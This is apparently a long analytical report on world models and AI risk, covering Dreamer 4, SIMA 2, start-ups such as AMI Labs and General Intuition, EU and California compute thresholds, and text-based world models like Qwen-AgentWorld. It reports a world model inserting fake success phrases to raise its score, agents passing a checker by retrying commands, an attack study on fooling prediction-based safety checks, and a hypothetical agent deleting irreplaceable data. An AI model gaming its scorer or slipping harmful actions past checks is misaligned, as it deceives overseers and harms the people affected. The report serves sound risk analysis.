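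The agent in the table learned from recordings with full action labels. In a separate test, the researchers gave the world model all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the action labels, which record key presses and mouse movements, for only some of them. With 100 hours of labels, the model got 85 percent of the benefit of full labeling on one measure of video accuracy and all of it on another. With 10 hours, the figures were 53 and 75 percent. When the labels covered only the game's ordinary landscapes, the model got 76 to 80 percent of the benefit in two regions full of lava and towers, which it had seen only in unlabeled video.

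This matters for premise 3 because a shortage of action labels could have limited these models. V-JEPA 2-AC also needed few labels. Neither result shows that one model can cover many domains, but labeled data looks like less of an obstacle than one might have thought.

### A policy without a planner

Dreamer 4's policy is a small addition to the world model's network, so it uses what that network has learned about the game. But Hafner and colleagues describe no search over predicted futures to compare actions during play. In LeCun's terms, the policy always acts in Mode 1, which bypasses any guardrails on predicted states.

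The lack of a planner also limits how far ahead the agent's choices reach. Future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.997 per action. At 20 actions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 55 percent of its full value, one a minute away for less than 3 percent, and one 20 minutes away for practically nothing. The researchers gave the agent the long-range plan for finding a diamond, as a list of 25 steps from collecting ten logs to mining diamonds. An agent trained this way has little reason to protect resources for later, unless they help with its current task.

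The developers took several precautions against flaws in the world model. They trained its predictions on ordinary play and left out the extra recordings of successful tasks, because a model trained on too many successes will predict success too often. They also kept the current task out of the inputs to its predictions, since the model might otherwise learn that diamonds tend to appear when someone is looking for one. The penalty for straying from human play also helps, because the model is most likely to be wrong about actions that no player took.

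A person playing inside Dreamer 4's world model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. In the best earlier model, a player could complete only five, and large structures tended to appear after the player had placed a few blocks. But Dreamer 4's model keeps only the last 9.6 seconds in memory, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Hafner and colleagues call it far from a full copy of the game.

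A system for training dangerous agents would need both varied scenes and precise control, and neither Genie 3 nor Dreamer 4 provides both. Genie 3 generates many kinds of scenes but supports few actions. Dreamer 4 supports Minecraft's full set of mouse and keyboard actions, but its agent operated only in that game.

### SIMA 2 puts a language model in the game

The agent that DeepMind has tested inside Genie 3 is built on a language model. The SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast version of Gemini, on recordings of people playing three-dimensional games. SIMA 2 receives an instruction and the images on the screen, then writes text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. It can also write out its reasoning. When told to go to the house the color of a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red one and walked there.

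After the imitation stage, the team used reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check. In the games used for training, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players, though it was still clearly weaker at combat and gathering resources. The comparison slightly favors the agent, because the human players had the same time limits, some as short as three seconds, and did better without them.

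A news report on the launch, *Google's SIMA 2 agent uses Gemini to reason and act*, put SIMA 1's success rate on complex tasks at 31 percent and people's at 71 percent. The SIMA Team has since made the tests much harder, so doubling SIMA 1's 31 percent would not give SIMA 2's score.

The team also tested the agents on two games absent from the training data. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 succeeded at least once on 26 of 50 kinds of task, compared with two for SIMA 1. Its success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game. People who had never played either game succeeded on 19 percent of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32 percent of a sample from ASKA. The team says SIMA 2 is approaching this level but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, because people tended to fail by running out of time and the agent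 by searching in the wrong places.

Gemini can't do this without the extra training. On the team's automatic tests, the untuned Flash-Lite model succeeded 3.2 percent of the time and the more capable Gemini Pro 7.0 percent. After training on play, the same kind of network performed close to human level, and it needed no separate world model to plan with. The untuned models' low scores could support the missing-world-model objection, as evidence that reading about the world doesn't teach a model to act in it. But the trained network's success counts against premise 2, at least for short tasks. It is weaker evidence about long tasks, where the team admits that SIMA 2 still has trouble, partly because it remembers only its most recent interactions.

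A second language model can supply some of what SIMA 2 lacks. In one setup, Gemini Pro processes the recent video, gives SIMA 2 instructions and keeps written notes to use later. The pair built a campfire by following a diagram. In this system, a language model does the long-range planning, rather than a world model.

### Who sets the tasks and who scores them

The most important part of the work for AI risk is a procedure that lets SIMA 2 improve without further human demonstrations. One Gemini model looks at the game and proposes a task. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts. The first model can also use the results to propose more practice where SIMA 2 is weak.

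In the game ASKA, SIMA 2 initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience. The same Gemini-based scorer provided both these scores and the training signal, so some of the gain could reflect behavior that the scorer rates highly but that isn't better play. The researchers had adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences, but only on a small set of videos.

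A second test is more convincing. The team let the Gemini model choose the practice tasks and then guided the improved agent through the game by hand. The agent got as far as building a shelter within an hour, much further than the original SIMA 2.

The SIMA Team repeated the procedure inside Genie 3. SIMA 2 practiced in generated cities on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores often rose by 25 points or more, and they also rose on most tasks in generated natural landscapes, where it had not practiced. The team calls this a preliminary example. The tasks mostly involved walking to something, and the gains again depend on scores assigned by Gemini.

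Each round of this procedure selects behavior by its results, which is the process that Byrnes considers dangerous. People don't choose the individual tasks or scores. But the relocation claim doesn't describe this system well, because the world model is where the agent trains, while language models supply the agent, its tasks and its scores. If such an agent became dangerous, it would be a language-model agent that world-model research had helped to train. Someone who stopped worrying about language models because they lack world models would miss this risk.

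SIMA 2 is a long way from that point. It acts only in games and generated scenes. Its interface is more general than its skills, though, because it looks at a screen and uses 96 keys and a mouse, as an office worker does. (For agents that work through software, developers are building a different kind of training ground, from text models that predict how programs respond.)

### What DeepMind says about general AI and about risk

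Parker-Holder and Fruchter call world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" because they let agents train in an unlimited range of simulated environments. Unlike LeCun's case for planning, this reason applies even to an agent that never uses a world model once deployed.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Shane Legg, one of its founders, co-authored the SIMA 2 paper, which presents the system as a critical step toward general-purpose agents and suggests that skills learned in virtual worlds could eventually transfer to robots. Google's *Project Genie* makes a similar case for world models, arguing that DeepMind's chess and Go programs each mastered one environment but that AGI has to deal with the diversity of the real world.

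DeepMind says much less about the risks. Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that Genie 3's open-ended and real-time abilities create "new challenges for safety and responsibility", but they don't say what these are. The SIMA Team singles out self-improvement as a reason for care. In both cases DeepMind responded by involving its internal responsibility team and limiting outside access to a small group, made up of academics and creators for Genie 3 and academics and game developers for SIMA 2. Google has since opened a prototype based on Genie 3 to US adults who subscribe to its AI Ultra plan.

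World models also make training safer, which Hafner and colleagues give as a reason for their approach. A half-trained policy could hurt somebody if it controlled a real robot, but it can't while it acts only inside a world model. This doesn't make the finished policy safe, and it removes a practical limit on how much trial and error an agent can go through.

Neither the Genie 3 announcement nor the SIMA 2 paper names a particular harm or a result that would lead DeepMind to stop. This omission seems adequate for an agent that picks berries in a Viking game, but it is less adequate for the agents the SIMA Team eventually hopes to build, which would "invent and learn new tasks endlessly". An obvious precaution would be for people to regularly review the tasks Gemini proposes and the attempts it scores highest, and to pause the training when their judgments begin to differ from Gemini's.

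## World-model start-ups: products, secrecy and the rules that apply

Google DeepMind has published a frontier safety policy, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Three younger companies have raised large sums to build world models, and none appears to have published such a policy. How much this matters depends on what each is building. AMI Labs is working toward agents that plan, World Labs makes a simulator, and General Intuition trains agents on recordings of people playing video games.

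### AMI Labs is preparing to build agents

AMI Labs, LeCun's company, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put its valuation at $3.5 billion before the new money. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, the founders had hoped for €500 million and got about €884 million, although the company had no product and no research results in its own name. Its backers include Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures and the Dassault group, which fits its aim of winning industrial customers.

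AMI said at its launch it would start with research and gradually bring in commercial partners, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde*. In September 2026 it was still at the research stage and had no plans to announce a product or a schedule. Its researchers publish papers, including the one on H-JEPA, but these don't reveal what the company intends to sell.

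In an early partnership, AMI is working with Nabla, a healthcare company co-founded by AMI's chief executive, Alexandre Lebrun. They aim to simulate the complex operations of busy healthcare settings, according to VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*. Such a model would presumably have to predict what staff and patients do, which is much harder than predicting where a robot arm will move, and more relevant to risk.

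AMI's long-term goal is clearer than its products. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that AMI wants to develop a "universal world model" as the basis for a generally intelligent system, but gives no date. AMI also wants its systems to have persistent memory and to reason and plan. These goals amount to a plan to build agents, even if the company has so far built only some of the parts.

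AMI's public position on safety is mostly the argument LeCun made for his 2022 design. In a Newsweek interview quoted by VentureBeat, he said that people can give these systems goals and that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". That leaves open whether the goals are the right ones. AMI doesn't yet need release criteria because it has nothing to release, but it has more than enough money to build a system that would need them.

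### World Labs makes a simulator

World Labs ceased to be an independent start-up in November 2026, when the chip maker AMD completed its purchase of the company and Fei-Fei Li became AMD's chief scientist. AMD had announced the all-stock deal in September at about $8.2 billion, and the shares were worth about $8 billion at closing, according to Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026). AMD had also invested in World Labs' $1 billion funding round in February, as Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* reported.

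World Labs' first commercial product, Marble, generates three-dimensional scenes that users can explore. Its newer model, Atlas, accepts text, images, video and three-dimensional data. Atlas assigns each image it receives a position in space (World Labs, *Atlas*, 2026). A user then draws a path for a camera, and Atlas generates up to a minute of video showing what the camera would see. On November 12, World Labs released Atlas tools for creators and an interface that lets developers build the model into their own software.

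A week earlier the company had put a real-time version on the web as Frameboy, a demonstration that looks like a handheld game console. Visitors pick a world, wait a little over ten seconds and then walk around in it at up to 15 frames a second, according to IT之家's *李飞飞 World Labs 团队发布“游戏掌机”Frameboy* (2026). The controls move the visitor and turn the view. Here Atlas predicts how a place looks from another viewpoint, a much more limited task than predicting what would happen if somebody knocked over a shelf.

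Atlas has no goals because nothing in it ranks outcomes. It was trained to minimize an error, but that error measures how well its output matches the data. Given a camera path, Atlas returns the view along it, and it does not rank paths by whether anyone gets hurt.

A customer who wanted to make Atlas part of an agent would have to add several components. Suppose a company wants a robot to fetch boxes in its warehouse. It could photograph the building, have Atlas reconstruct it, and convert the result into surfaces for a physics engine. It would then need a simulated robot with realistic motors and sensors, a cost function that rewards delivered boxes and penalizes collisions, either a planner or a policy trained in the simulation, and a real robot. The same reconstruction could be used with a different cost function to train a robot to evade the warehouse's security guards.

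Reconstruction also makes model exploitation possible. In one of World Labs' examples, Atlas produces an aerial view from a single photograph of a garden. The garden is accurate, but Atlas invents the surroundings and needs two more photographs to make the whole scene accurate. An invented doorway is harmless in a film, but a planner looking for the shortest route through the warehouse might well choose it because it looks like a shortcut.

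World Labs is already working on some of the missing steps. In July 2026, its *Research & Insights* described a method for reconstructing real places, training and testing robot policies in the reconstructions, and moving the policies to real robots. The Atlas announcement also says world models should help robots plan actions. So World Labs sells a simulator today but expects some customers to build agents with it.

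Results from Odyssey, a California start-up, suggest that the last step can be fairly small. Odyssey sells a scene generator called Odyssey-3 and, for each use, attaches a specialized controller that turns the model's predictions into commands. According to Inc. Russia, the company claims that this combination controlled several robot arms after a few dozen hours of demonstrations, and that the robots recovered from failed grasps although the demonstrations contained none. A controller trained on about two hours of the game Grand Theft Auto V also worked in Red Dead Redemption 2 without further training. These results come from the company itself, and its public preview only generates environments. If they hold up, though, a customer might need little time to add an agent to a product sold without one.

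In mid-November, the footer of World Labs' home page linked to its terms of service, privacy policy and security page, but not to a frontier safety policy. Tom's Hardware reported that the company said it remains committed to "widely accessible open models". If World Labs releases a model that anyone can download, the company will have little control over which cost functions people attach to it.

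### General Intuition trains agents on game clips

General Intuition is the closest of the three to selling an agent. It has the same parent company as Medal, a platform for sharing gameplay clips. The clips show the game from the player's point of view and come with a record of the player's actions, which YouTube videos lack. Hafner and colleagues had only 2,541 hours of such recordings for Dreamer 4. Medal's users are on course to upload 3 billion clips a year, according to PocketGamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation* (2026).

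General Intuition trains world models and action models, which choose an action based on what they perceive, according to IO+'s *Jeff Bezos invests in Dutch AI startup General Intuition* (2026). An action model is therefore a policy. Chief executive Pim de Witte compares the training to how Tesla trains its driving software, and says the model can act in many environments, "including in the real world". He expects the skill to transfer from games to remote-controlled robots because people operate both by moving a controller in response to what they see.

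Investors seem to believe him. Pascoe (2026) reported in *Dutch AI firm General Intuition raises $320 million in new round* that the company had raised $454 million by June 2026. Another $220 million in September brought the total to $674 million. Its valuation rose from $2.3 billion in a round that closed in January to $6.2 billion. Outsiders still have little to test. In September the company opened a waiting list for partners who want early access to its models.

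Byrnes's argument that imitation passes on ordinary decency doesn't fit game recordings well. An agent that imitates Fortnite players would learn to shoot other people for fun, which is acceptable only inside the game. General Intuition would need to filter its clips or train the agent further before it controls a truck, because the recordings don't show how the players would behave around real people.

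The company's public statements concern data, capabilities and customers far more than safety. Its founder and its office are in New York, but de Witte deliberately registered the company in the Netherlands. "They can theoretically stop us in America, but they cannot completely stop the model," he told the newspaper NRC, according to IO+. He may have had politics or trade restrictions in mind, but a structure that makes a model hard for one government to stop would also make it hard to stop for safety reasons.

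The relocation claim fits some of these companies better than others. The company with the most agent-like product relies on a policy, which can act without querying a world model. Another company has the most developed world model but sells it without a planner. Only AMI intends to combine a world model with a planner, as LeCun proposed, and it has disclosed the least about its plans.

### Why the companies say so little

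The silence is partly deliberate. AMI co-founder Michael Rabbat said at a panel on world models at the All In conference in September 2026 that the company would talk about its projects when it was ready, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*. Alex de Vigan, who runs Physicl, which provides data to companies in the field, said that his data had been useful but that he didn't know what the companies were building with it.

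Cadena 3 compares the start-ups' situation to a dark forest, where staying unnoticed is safer because nobody knows who else is there. A visible success would attract competitors. The companies also have enough money that they don't have to commit to one product, and the same world model might serve a driverless car or a humanoid robot. AMI has started work in both manufacturing and biomedicine without saying which comes first.

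This is ordinary commercial secrecy, not evidence that anyone is hiding a dangerous system, but it makes forecasts less reliable. Companies decide what a system can act on and who sets its goal when they design a product, and research papers rarely settle either question. Outsiders might not learn that a company had connected a world model to a planner and a wide range of tools until the product appeared, unless a rule required earlier disclosure.

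### Which models the law covers

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, meaning models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give an indicative test with two parts:

- the model's training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication), and
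- the model can generate language, as text or audio, or can generate images or video from text.

The guidelines exempt a model that passes the test but lacks generality, and they cover one that fails it but is exceptionally general. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The duties most relevant here, to assess and reduce severe risks, apply only to models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have this risk, and the Commission can also designate models below that figure.

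California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to foundation models regardless of what they generate. It defines these as models trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training, including the developer's later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report when they release one and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework.

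Well-funded start-ups can reach these thresholds. The table assumes a rented processor that averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour.

| Operations | What the threshold triggers | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | First part of the EU test for general-purpose models | 69,000 | $170,000 |
| 10²⁵ | EU presumption of systemic risk | 6.9 million | $17 million |
| 10²⁶ | SB 53's compute test for frontier models | 69 million | $170 million |

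On these assumptions, AMI could pay for a training run above the highest threshold with about a sixth of the money it raised in March.

### A predictor that generates neither text nor pictures

The planners that LeCun's collaborators have published are much too small to qualify. LeWorldModel trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. Even a processor that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second for ten hours would complete only 3.6 × 10¹⁹, which is less than a two-thousandth of the lower EU figure. (Byrnes expects even a dangerous successor to language models to need little compute.)

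If AMI trained a much larger latent-state predictor with 10²⁴ operations, the model would exceed the compute threshold in the EU test by a factor of ten but would not meet the second part of the test, because its output is a list of numbers. The guidelines' examples support this reading, since they exclude models built specifically to play video games or to model weather or physical systems.

The exception for unusually general models might still apply. If AMI achieved its universal world model, and customers used it to run factories and simulate hospitals, it would be hard to argue that the model wasn't general. AMI could answer that the model performs only one task, prediction, and that its customers' planners perform the others. The guidelines don't resolve this, and they don't bind the courts.

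The question is theoretical for now, because the Act's definition excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market. This exemption makes sense for a small experiment, but a company with a billion dollars could spend years on research and take on the duties only once the system is finished.

The predictor doesn't output text or pictures, but that wouldn't automatically exclude it from SB 53's definition of a foundation model. A model trained on internet video has a broad data set, and V-JEPA 2's encoder can serve both robot control and question answering. It is unclear whether the predictor meets the requirement for "generality of output". Latent states can describe almost any scene, which suggests generality, but they mean nothing until another component uses them. In any case, at 10²⁴ operations the predictor would fall short of the compute threshold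 by a factor of 100. If it exceeded the threshold, AMI would have to publish a transparency report on release, but it would not have to publish a safety framework unless it had large revenues.

The other two companies come out differently.

| Test | Large latent-state predictor | Atlas | General Intuition's action model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: type of output | Fails | Passes, because it generates images from text | Probably fails, because it outputs actions |
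| EU: more than 10²³ operations | Passes if training used 10²⁴ | Probably passes | Unknown |
| SB 53: foundation model | Uncertain | Probably | Uncertain |
| SB 53: more than 10²⁶ operations | Fails at 10²⁴ | Unknown | Unknown |
| SB 53: more than $500 million in revenue | Fails for AMI | Passes through AMD | Probably fails |

Atlas is the most likely of the three to count as a general-purpose model in Europe, even though it has no goals and chooses no actions. General Intuition's action model is the closest to an agent, but it resembles the game-playing models that the guidelines exclude. It could lose that exclusion if it can act competently in most games and in the real world, as the company claims, because such a model is plainly general. According to IO+, De Witte estimated the company's 2025 revenue at around $40 million, which would be far below the level at which California requires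 a developer to publish a safety framework.

A customer who turns a simulator into an agent may also escape the rules for general-purpose models. Under the EU guidelines, somebody who modifies such a model counts as its new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Training a controller on two hours of game recordings would use a tiny fraction of that, and might not count as a modification. The finished system could still fall under the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, for example if it worked as a safety component of a machine. Those rules depend on what a system is for, so they suit a factory robot better than an agent that can take on any task.

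The EU's test also gives a lot of weight to the kind of output a model produces, which may have little to do with danger. In December 2025 LeCun and several engineers who later joined AMI published VL-JEPA, a vision-language model that predicts in latent space and converts the result into text only when needed, according to LeMagIT. If AMI attached a similar text decoder to its large predictor, the model would meet the test's output requirement. It would no longer meet it if AMI removed the decoder, although a planner could use the same predictions to choose the same actions with or without the decoder.

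## Language-model agents that are given a world model

AMI could attach a text decoder to a world model. Other developers instead give a world model to an existing language-model agent. If such an agent lacks only a world model, and a developer can supply one, the danger would stay with language-model agents.

### One command, from prediction to execution

A text-based world model receives the written record of a computer session and a proposed action, and it writes what the computer would show next. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a report from the Chinese company Alibaba, puts this as

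predicted observation = *f*(setup, observations so far, actions so far),

where *f* is a language model and the setup describes the machine and its software. An observation is the text in a terminal (a window for typed commands) or a written outline of the buttons and fields on a web page. A language-model agent continues such a record from the user's side, by choosing the next command. The world model continues it from the computer's side.

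Suppose somebody asks an agent to free 30 gigabytes on a research group's server, and the agent considers deleting a folder named "cache".

1. The world model reads the session so far and the delete command. It predicts that the folder will disappear, that free space will grow by 40 gigabytes and that no error will appear.
2. The agent, or a separate program, checks the predicted result against the task and against any rules, such as a ban on deleting people's documents. It finds no violation.
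3. The agent runs the command on the real server. The server's actual response goes into the record, and the next prediction starts from there.

An agent that requests predictions for several commands and runs the one with the best predicted result is a planner, like the cart's. It often doesn't need predictions, because it can try a command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the machine, and look at the result. But it can't copy another company's server or a person reading an email, so prediction matters most for actions that reach outside the agent's own machine and can't be undone.

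### Qwen-AgentWorld

The Qwen Team released its world model in June 2026 in two sizes, 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. The model covers terminals, programming projects, web search, web pages, Android phones, desktop computers and calls to external tools. It learned from more than 10 million recordings of agents at work, some of which the team had collected while developing its ordinary language models.

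In the last stage of training, another language model scored each prediction against what the real computer had shown. At first, the world model began to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions, which raised the score without making them more accurate. The team then added automatic checks that such phrases couldn't influence, and required exact matches wherever only one output was possible.

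On the team's own test of 2,170 predictions, the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100. Two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 58.3 and 57.8. This is a problem for premise 2, which says that language models lack a world model and that more training won't give them one. In software, the leading language models already predicted consequences about as well as a model built for the purpose. None of them was very good, though. On web search, where the right answer depends on pages that keep changing, the best score was 37.8.

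The Qwen Team used the predictions to train agents in two ways. In the first, a separate agent practiced on the world model instead of a real computer, much as SIMA 2 practiced in Genie 3, but in text. In the second, the agent itself learned to predict what a computer would show next before the team tested it on ordinary tasks. The table gives scores for agents with 35 billion parameters. The starting scores for Claw-Eval differ because the team began from different versions of the model.

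| How the agent used the world model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced on simulated everyday computer tasks | Claw-Eval | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Practiced with simulated tools | MCPMark | 21.5 | 33.8 |
| Practiced searching an invented web | WideSearch | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Learned to predict | Claw-Eval | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| Learned to predict | WideSearch | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Learned to predict | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
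| Learned to predict | SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 64.5 | 67.9 |

Simulated practice didn't always help on its own. With tools, it raised the MCPMark score only to 24.6. The score rose further once the team gave the simulator written instructions that described each system's hidden state and specified when to produce errors or withhold results. On a similar test, practice without these instructions slightly lowered the score.

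In the search experiment, the agent practiced without a real search engine, on invented facts such as a 2029 ranking of smartphones that don't exist. It still did better on real searches than an agent that had practiced with a live search engine, scoring 50.3 to 45.6. The simulator had instructions to leave details out of its search summaries, so the agent learned to open the pages themselves. Its page openings rose from 2.5 to 4.0 per task, while those of the agent with the live search engine fell to 1.5. The team wanted this habit, but an agent could adapt to an unintended quirk of the simulator in the same way.

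Learning to predict matters more to the objection that language models lack a world model, because it adds no separate component. In one example, an agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejected the list's address. Before training, the agent predicted that the server would route a message before checking the recipient, and it kept changing the routing settings until it ran out of time. After training, it correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient first, and it added the address to the right table. Across many such tasks, the share of the agent's explicit predictions that came true rose from 69.9 to 78.3 percent.

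These gains suggest that prediction can improve an agent even when the world model is implicit, which counts against the component reading of the objection. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction, because no other agent received the same amount of reinforcement learning on an unrelated task. An accuracy of 78 percent is also low for long plans. If errors were independent, ten predictions in a row would all be right less than 10 percent of the time, so the agent still has to check the real result after each step.

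### Meta's Code World Model

Meta's research laboratory had released a text-based world model nine months earlier, while LeCun still worked at the company. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes the model, a 32-billion-parameter language model trained on records of programs running. If a program sets *x* to 3 and then *y* to *x* + 4, the record lists the value of *x* after the first line and the values of both after the second. The team collected such records for more than 120 million short pieces of code and also used 3 million recordings of agents trying to repair software.

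To find out what each kind of data contributed, the team trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. Each row of the table adds one kind of data to the row above.

| Training data | Correct predictions of a program's output | Real software bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither world-model data nor code-change histories | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| + histories of code changes | 44.6% | 18.6% |
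| + records of programs running | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| + recordings of agents | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Training on records of running programs greatly improved prediction but didn't improve bug fixing. So a better world model doesn't necessarily make a better agent, at least at this model size and without the reinforcement learning that the full model later received. Training on recordings of agents did help, but those recordings show both what agents do and how computers respond, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

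Prediction served mainly as a training task for CWM. The team showed only early prototypes in which the model simulated a program as part of its reasoning, and left planning to future work. The full model fixed 53.9 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt each. It reached 65.8 percent when it wrote many candidate repairs along with new tests and chose among the repairs by actually running the tests, which is more reliable than predicting their results.

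Meta also tested the model for dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology before releasing it, and concluded that the release was unlikely to add meaningfully to the existing risk. The world-model start-ups have not publicly committed to such pre-release testing.

Neither team tested the full loop of predicting, checking and executing with a separate world model. It is still unknown how much a separate checker would add to a strong agent.

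### Model exploitation

The check on the delete command found no violation because the prediction was wrong. On most servers, a folder named "cache" holds temporary copies that nobody needs, but a researcher had saved the only copy of her results in this one.

| Plan | Predicted space freed | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress old logs | 12 GB | None | None |
| Move videos to slower storage | 31 GB | Slower access | Slower access |
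| Delete "cache" | 40 GB | None | A researcher's results |

The agent chooses the third plan because the world model failed to predict the loss. With a correct prediction, this plan would have ranked last. This is called model exploitation, and it can happen even when the cost function has no faults.

The underlying cause is selection. For any plan,

predicted benefit = true benefit + error.

Even if the errors average zero over all plans, the plan with the highest prediction tends to have a large positive error. Suppose true benefits and errors vary independently, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner then gets these results on average.

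| Plans compared | Predicted benefit of the chosen plan | True benefit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

In this case, a wider search still improves the result, although it falls increasingly short of the prediction. Rare but very large errors are worse, because a wide enough search will eventually find a disastrous option with an excellent predicted result.

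A checker that only approves or rejects commands has a similar weakness when the agent can try again. Suppose the checker misses 5 percent of harmful commands. If the agent proposes 20 different harmful commands and the misses are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. This can happen even if the agent intends no harm and just keeps revising its plan until a command passes.

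Training in a simulator can turn the same errors into habits, whether the simulator produces text or video. In response, the Qwen Team points out that its agents improved on tests in real environments. This shows that the agents hadn't only learned to exploit the simulator, but they may still have bad habits that the tests didn't measure.

### A test of the predictions under attack

An attacker can also look for errors in the world model. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk for an agent that checks its commands against a world model before running them. The possible harms it lists include unwanted commands, crashed systems, large bills and leaked secrets.

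The researchers built a benchmark of 700 short terminal scripts in seven categories, all designed to be hard to predict. They ran each script in a sandbox and compared the result with the predictions of CWM and the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model. The predicted output generally had to match exactly. They separately scored the exit code, a number that indicates whether a script succeeded.

| Share of correct predictions | Qwen-AgentWorld | CWM |
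|---|---|---|
| Exit code | 91% | 77% |
| Output, all scripts | 48% | 23% |
| Output, easiest category | 96% | 55% |
| Output, hardest category | 5% | 9% |

In the hardest category, Qwen-AgentWorld failed 95 percent of the time. Both models were biased toward predicting success. When a script finished normally, Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exit code correctly 97 percent of the time. When a script ended in an error or exceeded its limits, Qwen-AgentWorld was right less than half the time, and CWM was almost never right. This is a bad bias for a safety check, which is useful only if it catches the commands that go wrong.

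The 95 percent is not an estimate of how often an agent would do harm. The researchers chose difficult scripts because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Some of the outputs were impossible for anyone to predict reliably, and a mismatch can be harmless. No agent acted on the predictions in the experiment. Imgrund and colleagues knew of no publicly available agent system that relies on a world model, although research prototypes such as WebDreamer consult one.

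Imgrund and colleagues recommend safeguards for the world model, the agent and the real system. Developers should give the world model more information about the actual machine and expose it to attacks during training. The agent should remove misleading material before asking for a prediction, look up facts that the world model could only guess, and check whether several predictions agree. The real system should limit how much time, memory and text any command can use. More generally, they recommend treating both the agent and the world model as untrusted, so a favorable prediction should never be enough to permit an irreversible action.

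### Where errors enter the cycle

An error that appears in the prediction step can originate much earlier. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), a survey that cites 163 works, divides the cycle of observing, imagining, planning and acting into six stages. The right-hand column of the table applies these stages to the research group's server.

| Stage | How the folder could be lost |
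|---|---|
| Data and observations | In every training example, "cache" folders held only temporary files |
| State and memory | The agent read a note about the results earlier, but the note is no longer in the record it uses |
| Dynamics and imagination | The world model predicts that deleting the folder will harm nobody |
| Evaluation and planning | The score counts free space but not lost work, or the search settles on the one plan with a false prediction |
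| Action and control | The agent runs the command on a different server from the one it simulated |
| Feedback and update | The log records a success, and later training makes the same mistake more likely |

Model exploitation spans two of these stages, because the false prediction arises in imagination and the planner then selects it. Better average accuracy may not help, since a world model could get a thousand file sizes slightly wrong without consequence but cause serious harm by leaving out one folder's contents. Wang and colleagues call an error "decision-critical" if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plan ranks as safest.

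The survey also separates evidence about a model's predictions from evidence about plans, executed behavior and long-term operation. By this standard, *False Prophets* shows that the predictions are unreliable under attack, but not how often a complete agent acts on them. Wang and colleagues recommend defenses at several stages, such as predicting fewer steps ahead, penalizing uncertain plans, restricting what the agent may do and keeping a way to return to a safe state. The last of these, in the form of a server backup, would have protected the researcher's results against every error in the table.

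### Whether the danger would move

If adding a world model is enough to make a language-model agent dangerous, the danger will arise at the large laboratories, which already have the most capable agents. Their agents can operate computers, their customers give the agents access to their own systems, and they have a constant supply of recordings from which a model can learn prediction. AMI would have to build most of this from scratch. Premise 5, that no other kind of system will become dangerous first, would then probably be false.

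The evidence doesn't show that it is enough. Learning to predict added 3 to 13 points on the tests in the table above, a useful improvement in ordinary work but far from a new kind of agent. The Qwen Team's simulator sustained practice sessions of up to 50 steps, but nobody has shown that a text-based world model can support a plan that runs for weeks against people trying to stop it.

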